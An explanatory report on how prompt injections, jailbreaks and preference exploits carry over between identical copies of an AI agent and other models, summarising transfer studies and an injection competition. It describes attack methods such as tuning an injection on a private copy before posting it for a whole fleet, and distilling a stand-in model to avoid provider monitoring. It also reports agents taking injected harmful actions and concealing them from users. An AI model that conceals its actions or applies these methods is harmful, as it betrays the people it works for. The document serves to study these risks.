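# How far exploits of AI agents carry over to identical copies and to other models

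## What an exploit, a copy and a transfer are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening web pages, sending messages and buying things. An exploit is a way of getting an agent to serve an outsider at the expense of the person it works for. A con artist has to start more or less afresh with each human victim because people differ, but the same model can run in many agents at once. A trick that works on one of them may therefore work on the rest, or on agents built from other models, or on neither. This depends on what the agents share and what kind of weakness the trick uses.

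Suppose ten thousand customers use the same company's shopping agent to buy a kettle on the same afternoon, and every agent runs the same model. A seller who wants to increase his sales could put text on his product page that takes over any agent reading it. He could also leave the agents in control and arrange his offer to suit the way they normally choose. Either trick, if it works on the first customer's agent, might work on the other 9,999, and perhaps on a rival company's agents too. It's not obvious which trick would earn him more.

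### What copies share and where they differ

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. Given any text, they determine the probability of each possible next piece of text. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can therefore spread the training cost over millions of running instances. Similarly, if an exploit works on all of those instances, an attacker only has to develop it once to use it against them all.

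Besides its weights, an agent has a context and a scaffold. The context is the text a running model can read, including its instructions, the conversation so far, documents and stored memory. The scaffold is the software that supplies this text and carries out the actions the model outputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model combined with a scaffold, and counts tools, communication protocols and memory as parts of the scaffold. Two agents that run the same weights are copies of each other, even if their contexts and scaffolds differ. A fleet is many copies deployed at once, whether they have one owner or thousands.

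Other fields count agents differently. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the entity a user addresses to the memory thread of a conversation, so ten thousand conversations would be ten thousand entities. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to group AI systems by shared goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's goals. Neither way of counting determines which agents are vulnerable to the same exploit. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating with each other have opposed goals, but they may fall for the same trick if they run the same weights.

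A brand name also doesn't reliably show whether two agents are copies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses conversations that switch models partway, as when a service routes a hard question to a slower reasoning model. The kettle seller may therefore be dealing with two models under one brand name.

Copies with identical weights can still respond differently to the same attack, and the most basic reason is chance. The model produces probabilities, and the scaffold usually draws from them at random, so the same copy given the same text twice may act differently. An exploit therefore has a probability of success on any one run. If that probability is 30 percent, the exploit will succeed against about 3,000 of ten thousand agents in otherwise identical conditions, with a standard deviation of 46, so chance may spare a particular agent but barely changes the total. If the attacker can make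 five independent attempts on the same agent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 83 percent.

Contexts also vary. One customer asks for the cheapest kettle, another wants one light enough for an elderly parent, and a third has an agent that remembers a bad experience with the brand. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing can change an agent's behaviour a lot, so an attack that works in one conversation may fail in another.

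Copies of a model can also differ in their scaffold, the software around the model. One owner's scaffold might strip suspicious text from a page before the model reads it, while another's asks the customer to confirm each purchase. Repeated attempts don't average out these differences. Across 10,000 agents, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of 30 percent could mean that the attack works on every agent three times in ten, so retrying helps the attacker. It could also mean that the attack always works on 3,000 agents whose scaffold fails to stop it and never works on the rest, which makes retrying useless.

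### Two kinds of exploit

An input-handling exploit is text or an image that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of doing its task. In a harmless example, a product page for a kettle contains an instruction for AI agents to end their reports with a limerick, and an agent shopping for a customer buys the kettle and adds a limerick to its report. An attack is an indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in material the agent reads while working. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that jailbreaks a model when added to a request.

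Such attacks are possible because instructions and data reach a model as text through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but language models have no such built-in division. The guidance suggests thinking of them as "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can talk them into misusing authority someone else gave them.

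A preference exploit is an offer, or a way of presenting one, that uses the agent's own way of choosing to lead it to a worse choice, without changing its instructions. For example, an agent that tends to pick the first product on a page may well buy the first of two identical mugs even if it costs fifty cents more, while still doing the job its owner gave it.

A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) scores each product *i* as

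U_i = α·q_i − β·p_i + B_i

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, α and β are the weights the agent gives them, and *B* collects everything else that moves the choice, such as position on the page or a badge. The agent then picks at random, with better odds for higher scores. Between two products, the chance of picking the first is 1/(1 + e^−(U₁−U₂)).

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, define the price-equivalent of a sales cue as how much more a product with the cue can cost before the agent picks it over an otherwise identical one only half the time. For example, if two identical mugs have the same price and the cue adds a bias term B = 1 to the first mug's score, the agent picks that mug 73 percent of the time. If each extra dollar lowers the score by 0.25, the choice returns to an even split when the first mug costs four dollars more. In a model of this form,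 the price-equivalent is the cue's pull divided by the agent's sensitivity to price, B/β, so a large value can mean either a strong cue or an agent that is barely sensitive to price.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer formula of the same type, with separate terms for row, column, badges, ratings and reviews. Two older ideas from decision theory also belong to this class. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but with less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the agent's stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens.

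### Telling them apart

Exploits differ in what the agent is doing when it goes wrong. In an input-handling exploit, the agent is carrying out an instruction that came from the attacker. The limerick was an example, since it had nothing to do with buying a kettle. In a preference exploit, the agent is still carrying out its own task, but its choice rule responds to something irrelevant to that task, as when the agent buying a mug chose the first of two. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a taxonomy of web traps for agents, by Google DeepMind researchers, that makes nearly the same distinction. It lists hidden instructions, which target an agent's perception, separately from emotive or authoritative-sounding content, which distorts its conclusions.

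The test requires a cue to be "irrelevant", which is hard to judge. If a kettle's page truthfully describes it as a best-seller, the agent can learn from that, because buyers may have found out things about the kettle that the specifications leave out. A careful human shopper might pay a bit extra for such a kettle. Buecheler and colleagues therefore don't treat a cue's effect on choices as proof of irrational bias. When a claim carries information, their price-equivalent combines the value of that information with the effect of the wording.

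Framing is a cleaner case of exploitation than the best-seller claim. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so an agent that pays more for a product described the first way is paying only for the wording. When an agent pays more for a product labelled a best-seller, only the part of the premium above what popularity is really worth counts as exploitation. That worth is generally unknown, so the whole premium is an upper bound on the exploitation.

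Whether it is reasonable to favour products in the top row also depends on the setting. Allouah and colleagues shuffled their products at random, so the top row carried no information in their experiment. On a real shopping site, the top row often reflects past sales or relevance to the search, so favouring it may be quite reasonable unless the position has been sold.

If the best-seller claim is false, the seller is lying, and a lie can mislead even an agent whose choice rule is flawless. Deception fits neither class neatly. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies an attacker who plants false statements in an agent's stored memory for the agent to retrieve and act on in a later session. The agent is responding to information that would be relevant if true, not following an order. Because memory is part of the context, the planted statements affect only copies that read the same store, even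 if many others share the weights.

Some attacks bypass the model's decisions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about a coding agent that detected a compromise, but a safety classifier blocked its attempt to clean up. A reader objected that the attack was not a classic prompt injection because the model had never followed the malicious website's instructions. Willison agreed and said the confusion was in the agent's environment.

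### Universality and transfer

The phrase "this attack works everywhere" can mean that the attack is universal or that it transfers. An attack is universal if it works across many inputs or tasks on one model. It transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. These terms come from work on image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of this work, reserves "universal" for a single alteration that causes mislabeling across many pictures, and "transferability" for one that fools many models.

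Universality and transferability can occur separately. A suffix might get one model to answer every forbidden request but fail on the next model, or it might work on every model but for only one request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) aimed for both properties by searching for one suffix that would work for many requests and on several models. *GhostPrompt* (2026) pursues a different kind of universality, in which a single text prompt keeps working whatever image a user pairs it with.

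The ten thousand agents of one company share the same weights but receive different requests from customers. The kettle seller's text therefore needs universality, meaning that it has to work whatever the request. He needs transfer only when he targets the rival company's agents. The same survey lists a third property, robustness to the environment, which means that an altered picture still fools the classifier from another distance or under other lighting. An exploit that still works after a change of scaffold has a similar property.

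There are reasons to expect some transfer. Hammond and colleagues mention that developers train their models on heavily overlapping data, and sometimes on one another's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Measurements are needed to show how much transfer these similarities produce and whether it is the same for both classes of exploit.

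### A fixed string and a procedure that adapts

It also matters whether an attacker moving from one target to the next reuses a fixed string of text or a procedure for questioning each target and adjusting to its answers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes both. Some attackers optimise an input on a freely available model and then submit that exact input to a commercial one. Others refine a prompt step by step against the target itself. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a testing tool, uses a procedure. One component picks a trap from a library, and another adapts and escalates it over several turns of conversation.

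A procedure that succeeds on five models may have produced five different strings, each of which works only on the model it was made for. This shows that all five models are vulnerable to the method, but it is little evidence about whether they share a particular flaw. An attacker can reuse a fixed string with almost no effort, whereas a procedure requires queries to every new target, and each query is a chance for somebody to notice.

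Preference exploits can also be either fixed strings, such as a best-seller badge, or procedures. A money pump is usually a procedure, because the attacker has to find out which trades the particular agent would accept before lining up the offers.

Identical copies blur the distinction, which helps the attacker. If the kettle seller can get an account with the company, he has a copy of his own. He can run a long adaptive search against it in private, raising his price a little at a time or trying different wordings, and then post the best result on his page for the whole fleet to read. He has to run the search only once, but whether the result works on the customers' copies depends on how closely his copy's context and scaffold resemble theirs.

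### What has to be measured

Four quantities decide how much an exploit is worth against a fleet.

**Repeat rate** is the share of successful attacks that succeed again on the same model. It is usually higher than the attack success rate because the first round filters out many weak attacks. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks, 50 that work nine times in ten and 50 that work one time in ten. The first round yields about 50 successes, 45 from the strong half and 5 from the weak. About 41 of those 50 succeed again on a second try, so the repeat rate is 82 percent, compared with an attack success rate of 50 percent. Rerunning an attack in the same conversation shows only how much chance affects the result, but an attacker needs to know whether the attack works in new contexts and on other people's scaffolds.

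**Transfer rate** is the share of attacks successful on one model that also succeed on a different model. The rate depends on which model comes first. If 100 attacks work on model A, and only 20 of them (and no others) work on model B, the rate is 20 percent from A to B and 100 percent from B to A. The rate should also be compared with the share of all attacks that work on the second model. If that share is also 50 percent, a transfer rate of 50 percent is no sign of a shared weakness.

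**Value per success** is what the attacker gains each time an exploit works. For an input-handling exploit, the gain is limited by what the scaffold allows the agent to do, which may be making one purchase or accessing a mailbox and a bank account. A preference exploit only affects choices within the agent's task. If a cue has a price-equivalent of 10 percent, the seller of a $40 kettle can charge about $4 more and still win half the choices against an otherwise identical $40 kettle, or keep the price at $40 and win more of the sales.

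**How long an exploit keeps working** depends on who notices it and what they can change. An owner may notice a hijacked agent because it does something they never asked for. If the agent is tricked into paying $4 too much for a kettle they did ask for, the purchase looks normal and the exploit is harder to spot. An owner who repairs a scaffold protects only the agents that use it, while a developer who retrains the model changes every copy that takes the update. Because the updated model has new weights, the old exploit may or may not transfer to it, and Reid and colleagues advise testing any updated agent again.

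## Laboratory tests of jailbreaks moved between models

Most of what researchers know about transfer comes from jailbreaks, which are easy to test in bulk. A tester can send a model thousands of forbidden requests, each with some attack applied, and count how many it answers. To measure transfer, the tester develops or selects the attacks on one model, the source, and then tries them on another, the target. Attackers also have reasons to start on a different model from the one they want to exploit. Angell (2026) mentioned in a talk on his transfer research that companies may ban people who try out jailbreaks on their commercial models. An attacker can avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and can also look inside it.

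### The suffixes of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on several well-known commercial models of the time. The researchers searched for suffixes using 25 harmful requests and models from two open families, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 test requests sent to five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

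| Target | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column applies to an attacker who can try again with a different suffix, and the column before it applies to one who must use a single fixed string. The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers drew eight answers per request from that model and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

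With several suffixes to choose from, the success rate was 87 percent on GPT-3.5 and 2 percent on Claude 2, so it would be misleading to call the suffixes transferable without naming the target. The researchers suggested that the rates were high on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which made the source and target related.

They also noticed that a longer search could make a suffix transfer less well. Success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, although the suffix was no worse on the source models. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, likewise attribute poor transfer to overfitting, in which the search produces strings that depend on quirks of the source model's weights.

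Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the results of later attempts as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training. In his 2026 talk, Angell said that suffix attacks no longer work very well on most models, which refuse anyway.

### Measuring how alike two models are

To find out when a jailbreak will transfer, Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied a standard collection of 33 attacks to each of 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, giving about two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

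The team measured a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers, and its success as the highest of the ten scores. A prompt that gets nine refusals, which score 0, and one answer that scores 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 but a success of 0.9. They counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success there was at least 0.5.

They also measured how similar two models are. Inside a model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, its representation. The team compared which prompts had similar representations in each model, rather than comparing the lists directly, because lists from different models may have different lengths and the same position may mean different things. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and read off the representations about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose representations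 were closest to its own.

Two models are similar on this measure if they produce similar lists of neighbours. The score is the number of neighbours the lists share divided by the number of different neighbours on the two lists together. If the lists share *s* neighbours out of 100 on average, the score is

similarity = s / (200 − s)

Lists that share half their neighbours score 0.33, while random lists would share about one neighbour and score 0.005. The team rarely saw a score above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours.

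A jailbreak's strength on the source model better predicted its success on the target when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity seems sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. Angell called the correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the twenty models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

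The team measures transfer as the probability that a prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that doesn't. This probability can be high even when the transfer rate is low. Suppose only 1 percent of the prompts work on the target, and they are the 1 percent that were strongest on the source. The measure would then be 1, its highest possible value, even if most of the attacks that worked on the source failed on the target. A high value means that an attacker can use the source to pick out the most promising attacks, but there may still be few that work on the target.

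A listener at Angell's talk objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, though all the models in his study had gone through safety training. Developers often update models this way, so a new version of a fleet's model could score as nearly identical to the old one and still resist a jailbreak that used to work.

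### Making one model resemble another

Models from the same family often share training data, which might explain both their similarity and their shared weaknesses. To test whether similarity itself causes transfer, Angell and colleagues increased it through distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with some of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The teacher received no harmful requests during distillation.

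The training made the students more like their teachers. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two shared about 59 of 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distilling one model into another of the same family hardly changed their similarity, presumably because the two were already so alike.

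After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred to the teacher more often in all three pairs. The team showed this first with the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. Distillation doesn't change the teacher, so each prompt works on the teacher as well as it did before, and the transfer rate can rise only because different prompts now count as strong on the student.

For example, suppose 40 prompts are strong on the student and 10 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 25 percent. After distillation, the student resists 20 of the 30 prompts that the teacher resists. Of the 20 prompts still strong on the student, 10 work on the teacher, so the transfer rate rises to 50 percent. The attacker has no new attacks but wastes fewer attempts on the teacher.

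According to Angell, one well-known jailbreak was very strong on a Qwen model and weak on a Llama model. After distillation from the Llama model, the Qwen model began to refuse the jailbreak too, although the researchers had not trained it against that attack.

The team also created new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, which is better evidence of causation because the suffixes themselves could differ. Suffixes made on the distilled students transferred better in every pair. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50 percent in relative terms for a larger pair, and greater still for the largest. With only three pairs, which also differ in family, it's hard to know whether size explains the larger gains. Distillation also changes more about a student than its similarity score. For instance, the score levelled off early in training, while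 the transfer rate followed a somewhat different course. The authors think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

A student model can pick up its teacher's weakness to harmful requests even when it trains only on the teacher's harmless answers. Researchers call the wider phenomenon subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits of its teacher from training data that has no obvious connection with them. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, point out that there was good qualitative evidence for the effect but no systematic measurement of its size. To measure it, they altered two teacher models to varying degrees and distilled students from harmless data alone.

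The 52,000 instructions in the distillation experiment were ordinary. A customer could therefore train a stand-in for a closed model on its answers without sending any of the harmful requests that the provider can watch for.

### Persona prompts and ciphers

The conference version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), also found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Persona-style jailbreaks use ordinary language to make a harmful request seem acceptable, for example by giving the model a role to play. Cipher-based jailbreaks disguise the request by changing how it is written. The authors attribute the difference to models representing natural language in similar ways, so that a misleading story affects many of them similarly, whereas a cipher depends on quirks of a particular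 model.

Ciphers might also fail for a reason unrelated to safety training. Angell explained that a model may be unable to work out what a disguised request is asking for. It then gives a useless answer, which the scoring rightly counts as a failure. If this is common, some ciphers might transfer better to more capable models, which can read them.

Persona prompts also tend to be more successful on the source model, and strength on the source predicts transfer, so it's unclear how much of their advantage comes from natural language. They don't work on every model either. The well-known jailbreak that the distilled Qwen model learned to refuse is a persona prompt, and it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

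Researchers also disagree about whether such different attacks have the same effect inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports evidence that they do. It derives a "jailbreak vector", a direction in the model's internal representations, from one class of jailbreaks and uses it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. It also finds that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. Angell, however, suspects that persona prompts and suffixes work through different mechanisms. If there is a common mechanism, one repair might protect a whole fleet against many kinds of jailbreak.

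### What a successful suffix changes inside a model

Researchers can study how a jailbreak suffix works by comparing the same request with and without it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with four open models and 100 harmful requests. For the two smallest models, they generated 100 suffixes per request, or 10,000 per model, and tried each suffix on all 100 requests.

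Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which is a model's average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's representations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. If **v** is the refusal direction, **a** the representation of a request and **a′** the representation of the same request with a suffix, three quantities predict whether the suffix will work:

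- **Refusal connectivity**, **a·v**, is how far the request points in the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix. Suffixes work more often on requests for which this is low.
- **Suffix push**, **a·v − a′·v**, is how far the suffix moves the request away from refusal. A larger push means more transfer.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the representation at right angles to **v**. A larger shift also means more transfer.

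In a two-dimensional picture with refusal pointing to the right, a request might start at (5, 1) and move to (2, 4) when a suffix is added. Its connectivity before the suffix is 5, the push away from refusal is 3, and the orthogonal shift is 3. Since the orthogonal shift also matters, a suffix must be doing more than reducing refusal.

How similar two requests were in meaning mattered much less. Suffixes made for one request tended to work only slightly better on similar requests, and for one model they tended to work worse on them by one of two measures of similarity. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. This is a result about universality, and it means that giving copies of a model varied requests doesn't in itself protect them from a single string.

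Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a small Llama model, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on a small Qwen model than the Qwen suffixes did on Llama. They compared only one pair of models in this case, but if the pattern is general, weaker models are probably more at risk from suffixes that break a well-defended model than well-defended models are from suffixes that break a weaker one.

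### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

The jailbreaks described so far are all text, which an attacker can send to any language model. An attacker with access to a model's weights can also alter its internal representations directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) argues that text attacks transfer readily, while attacks on representations transfer only between models whose representations are geometrically aligned.

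The paper includes a proof for simple linear models. As a simplified example, suppose a model turns an input **x** into a representation **h** = W**x**, then uses its final weights **w** to compute a score **w·h**. A second model applies the same rotation R to both the representation and the final weights, giving R**h** and R**w**. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so both models give the same score for every input.

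If an attacker changes the input, both scores change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a nudge **d** to the representation, the first score changes by **w·d** and the second by (R**w**)**·d**. The most effective nudge for the first model points along **w**, but the second model's score depends on the direction R**w**, which could point anywhere. For a random rotation in *n* dimensions, the nudge typically keeps only about 1/√n of its effect. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, and the second score is as likely to move the wrong way as the right one.

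Rotation doesn't change the distances between representations, so these two models would have identical lists of neighbours and a similarity of 1 on the neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used. Attacks on the input would transfer between them, but attacks on the representation would not. A high score is therefore good evidence that text jailbreaks will transfer, but poor evidence that attacks on a model's internals will.

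Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also ran experiments. Their attacks on the representations of image classifiers and language models succeeded on the source models but didn't transfer to others. They also fine-tuned a single Llama model on three datasets and saved versions along the way. The 13 resulting models had different weights but closely aligned representations, and attacks on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well as on the source. Lightly retraining a fleet's model may therefore do little to stop even the attacks that transfer least.

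### Why image jailbreaks stay with one model

This theory was meant to explain a puzzling result about vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Schaeffer, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks (pictures optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests) on more than 40 open vision-language models. A picture optimised on one model had little or no effect on the others. Even a picture optimised on eight models at once didn't transfer to a new one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* confirms that text jailbreaks, by contrast, do transfer between these models.

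The proposed explanation is that text and pictures enter the model differently. Text arrives as words or pieces of words that all the models have learned to process. A picture passes through a projector, which converts image features into numbers the language model can use, and developers train a separate projector for each model. The same change to a picture can therefore shift the internal numbers of two models in unrelated directions.

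In one experiment, researchers skipped the projector and optimised the numbers that come out of it. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projector had stopped the others. This result is the best reply to the objection that calling image jailbreaks attacks on representations could seem like a label applied after the fact, since a picture is as much an input as a sentence is, and altered pictures do transfer between ordinary image classifiers. However, the experiments covered only models with a separate image component attached to a language model, so the explanation may not apply to models trained on text and images together from the start.

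The researchers describe mismatched components as a natural defence against transfer. This defence does not protect a fleet of identical copies, because they all have the same projector. An image jailbreak that fails on every other model can still work on the whole fleet, so a low transfer rate does not imply a low repeat rate.

### From open models to deployed ones

Because these researchers used open models, they could measure representations, retrain a model and check whether transfer changed. Outsiders can't do this with a closed commercial model, or even calculate its similarity to an open one, because the neighbour measure requires access to the representations. The 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues all date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tests also used single prompts and single answers, not agents that read hostile text while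 carrying out a task.

Deployed models often have safeguards around them. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs, because better safety training alone wouldn't remove the weaknesses that distillation exposes. A jailbreak then has to both transfer to the target model and get past the classifier. For example, if it works on 40 percent of requests and the classifier misses a tenth of those, the attacker succeeds on 4 percent of requests. Transfer rates measured on models without safeguards therefore don't show how often the same attacks would succeed against a protected agent.

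The way researchers score answers also affects the rates. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count harmless answers as successful jailbreaks because they aren't refusals, and so overestimate transfer. In the 2023 suffix tests, any reasonable attempt to carry out a request counted as a success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with scores that also depend on how useful the answer is.

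Laboratory tests can err in the other direction by missing rare successes. In later work, Angell drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, and found some requests that produced harmful answers only about once in 1,000 or 5,000 tries. At one in 5,000, a test that draws ten answers per prompt, already more than most jailbreak studies collect, has a 0.2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. But if 10,000 copies of the model each receive the prompt once, about two will give a harmful answer.

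## Prompt injections replayed on the same agent and on others

Unlike the laboratory tests of jailbreaks, a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, used agents that encountered hostile text during a task, among emails, files and web pages they had good reason to read. The organisers later reran thousands of successful attacks, both on the model each had originally worked on and on other models, which gave a repeat rate and a transfer rate for the same attacks.

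### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios began with a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The organisers left one gap in something an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment, and participants filled it with their own text. In one scenario the agent was checking for urgent emails, and participants tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Eighteen scenarios gave the agent tools such as email or shopping functions, 15 had it work on software, and eight had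 it operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal it to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5 percent. It took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its answer concealed the action in about 53 percent of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent. Its answers concealed about 24 percent of the harmful actions, so it must have taken such an action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed would therefore succeed against it about four times as often as one who needs to stay hidden.

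Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Resistance depended more on who had trained the model than on how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 get similar scores on a hard science test, but 8.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so participants don't seem to have been running out of attacks.

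### Running a successful attack again

For the replay, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the original 13 models and on two more, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't read images.

Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had succeeded against. In the Claude and GPT families, at least half succeeded again, about the same share as for much less resistant models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. An attack that has succeeded against a more resistant model is therefore not necessarily less likely to work again when the same text is reused.

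A repeat rate of 50 percent is a hundred times Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5 percent. If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance, about one in 200 successful attacks would have worked again. Most attempts must have had almost no chance of working, while a few had a good chance.

Each rerun used the same scenario and conversation as the original attack, so the repeat rate doesn't show how well these attacks would work in other contexts.

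In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that one successful email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. If the attack works only 50 percent of the time when repeated, the email would compromise about 500 agents on the first reading, and probably fewer if the inboxes differ in ways that affect the attack.

### When further tries help

An agent may read the same text more than once, for instance when a customer returns to a product page. If each try succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

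1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If *r* is 50 percent, at least one of five tries will succeed 97 percent of the time. This holds for an attack that works half the time, but the competition's repeat rates are averages over many attacks. Suppose again that half the attacks work 90 percent of the time and the other half work 10 percent of the time. The average is still 50 percent, but at least one of five tries with a randomly chosen attack will succeed only 70 percent of the time.

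Repeated tries are also not independent when little changes between them. Some scaffolds make the model choose its most probable output each time, so the same text in the same context will mostly produce the same result. A filter that blocks an attack once will probably block it again. An owner who notices a failed attempt may also remove the hostile text before the agent returns.

Tests that allow several attempts show how far measured success rates can differ from those the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for newer models on a benchmark built from the injection competitions. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.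 All rates are percentages.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Rate for one attempt | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7 | 63 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1 | 20.0 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts and badly wrong at a hundred. All three of the model's rates fit a simple mixture in which 63 percent of the test cases have a 7.5 percent chance of breaking on each attempt and the rest never break. This mixture gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them must include many cases in which repeated attempts hardly help.

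When an attacker posts one text for 10,000 copies to read, the risk depends more on the mix of strong and weak attacks than on their average success rate. If he picks a text at random from strong attacks that work 90 percent of the time and weak ones that work 10 percent of the time, it would take over either about 9,000 copies or about 1,000. He can improve his odds by testing texts on his own copy first. A strong text succeeds three times in a row 73 percent of the time and a weak one 0.1 percent of the time, so a text that passes three tests is almost certainly strong, at least in the context where he tested it.

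### From one model to another

Transfer rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against. This table shows Dziemian and colleagues' results for some of the source models.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number replayed | Transfer to other models | Transfer to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | same model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | at least 12% |
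| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | over 10% on all except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
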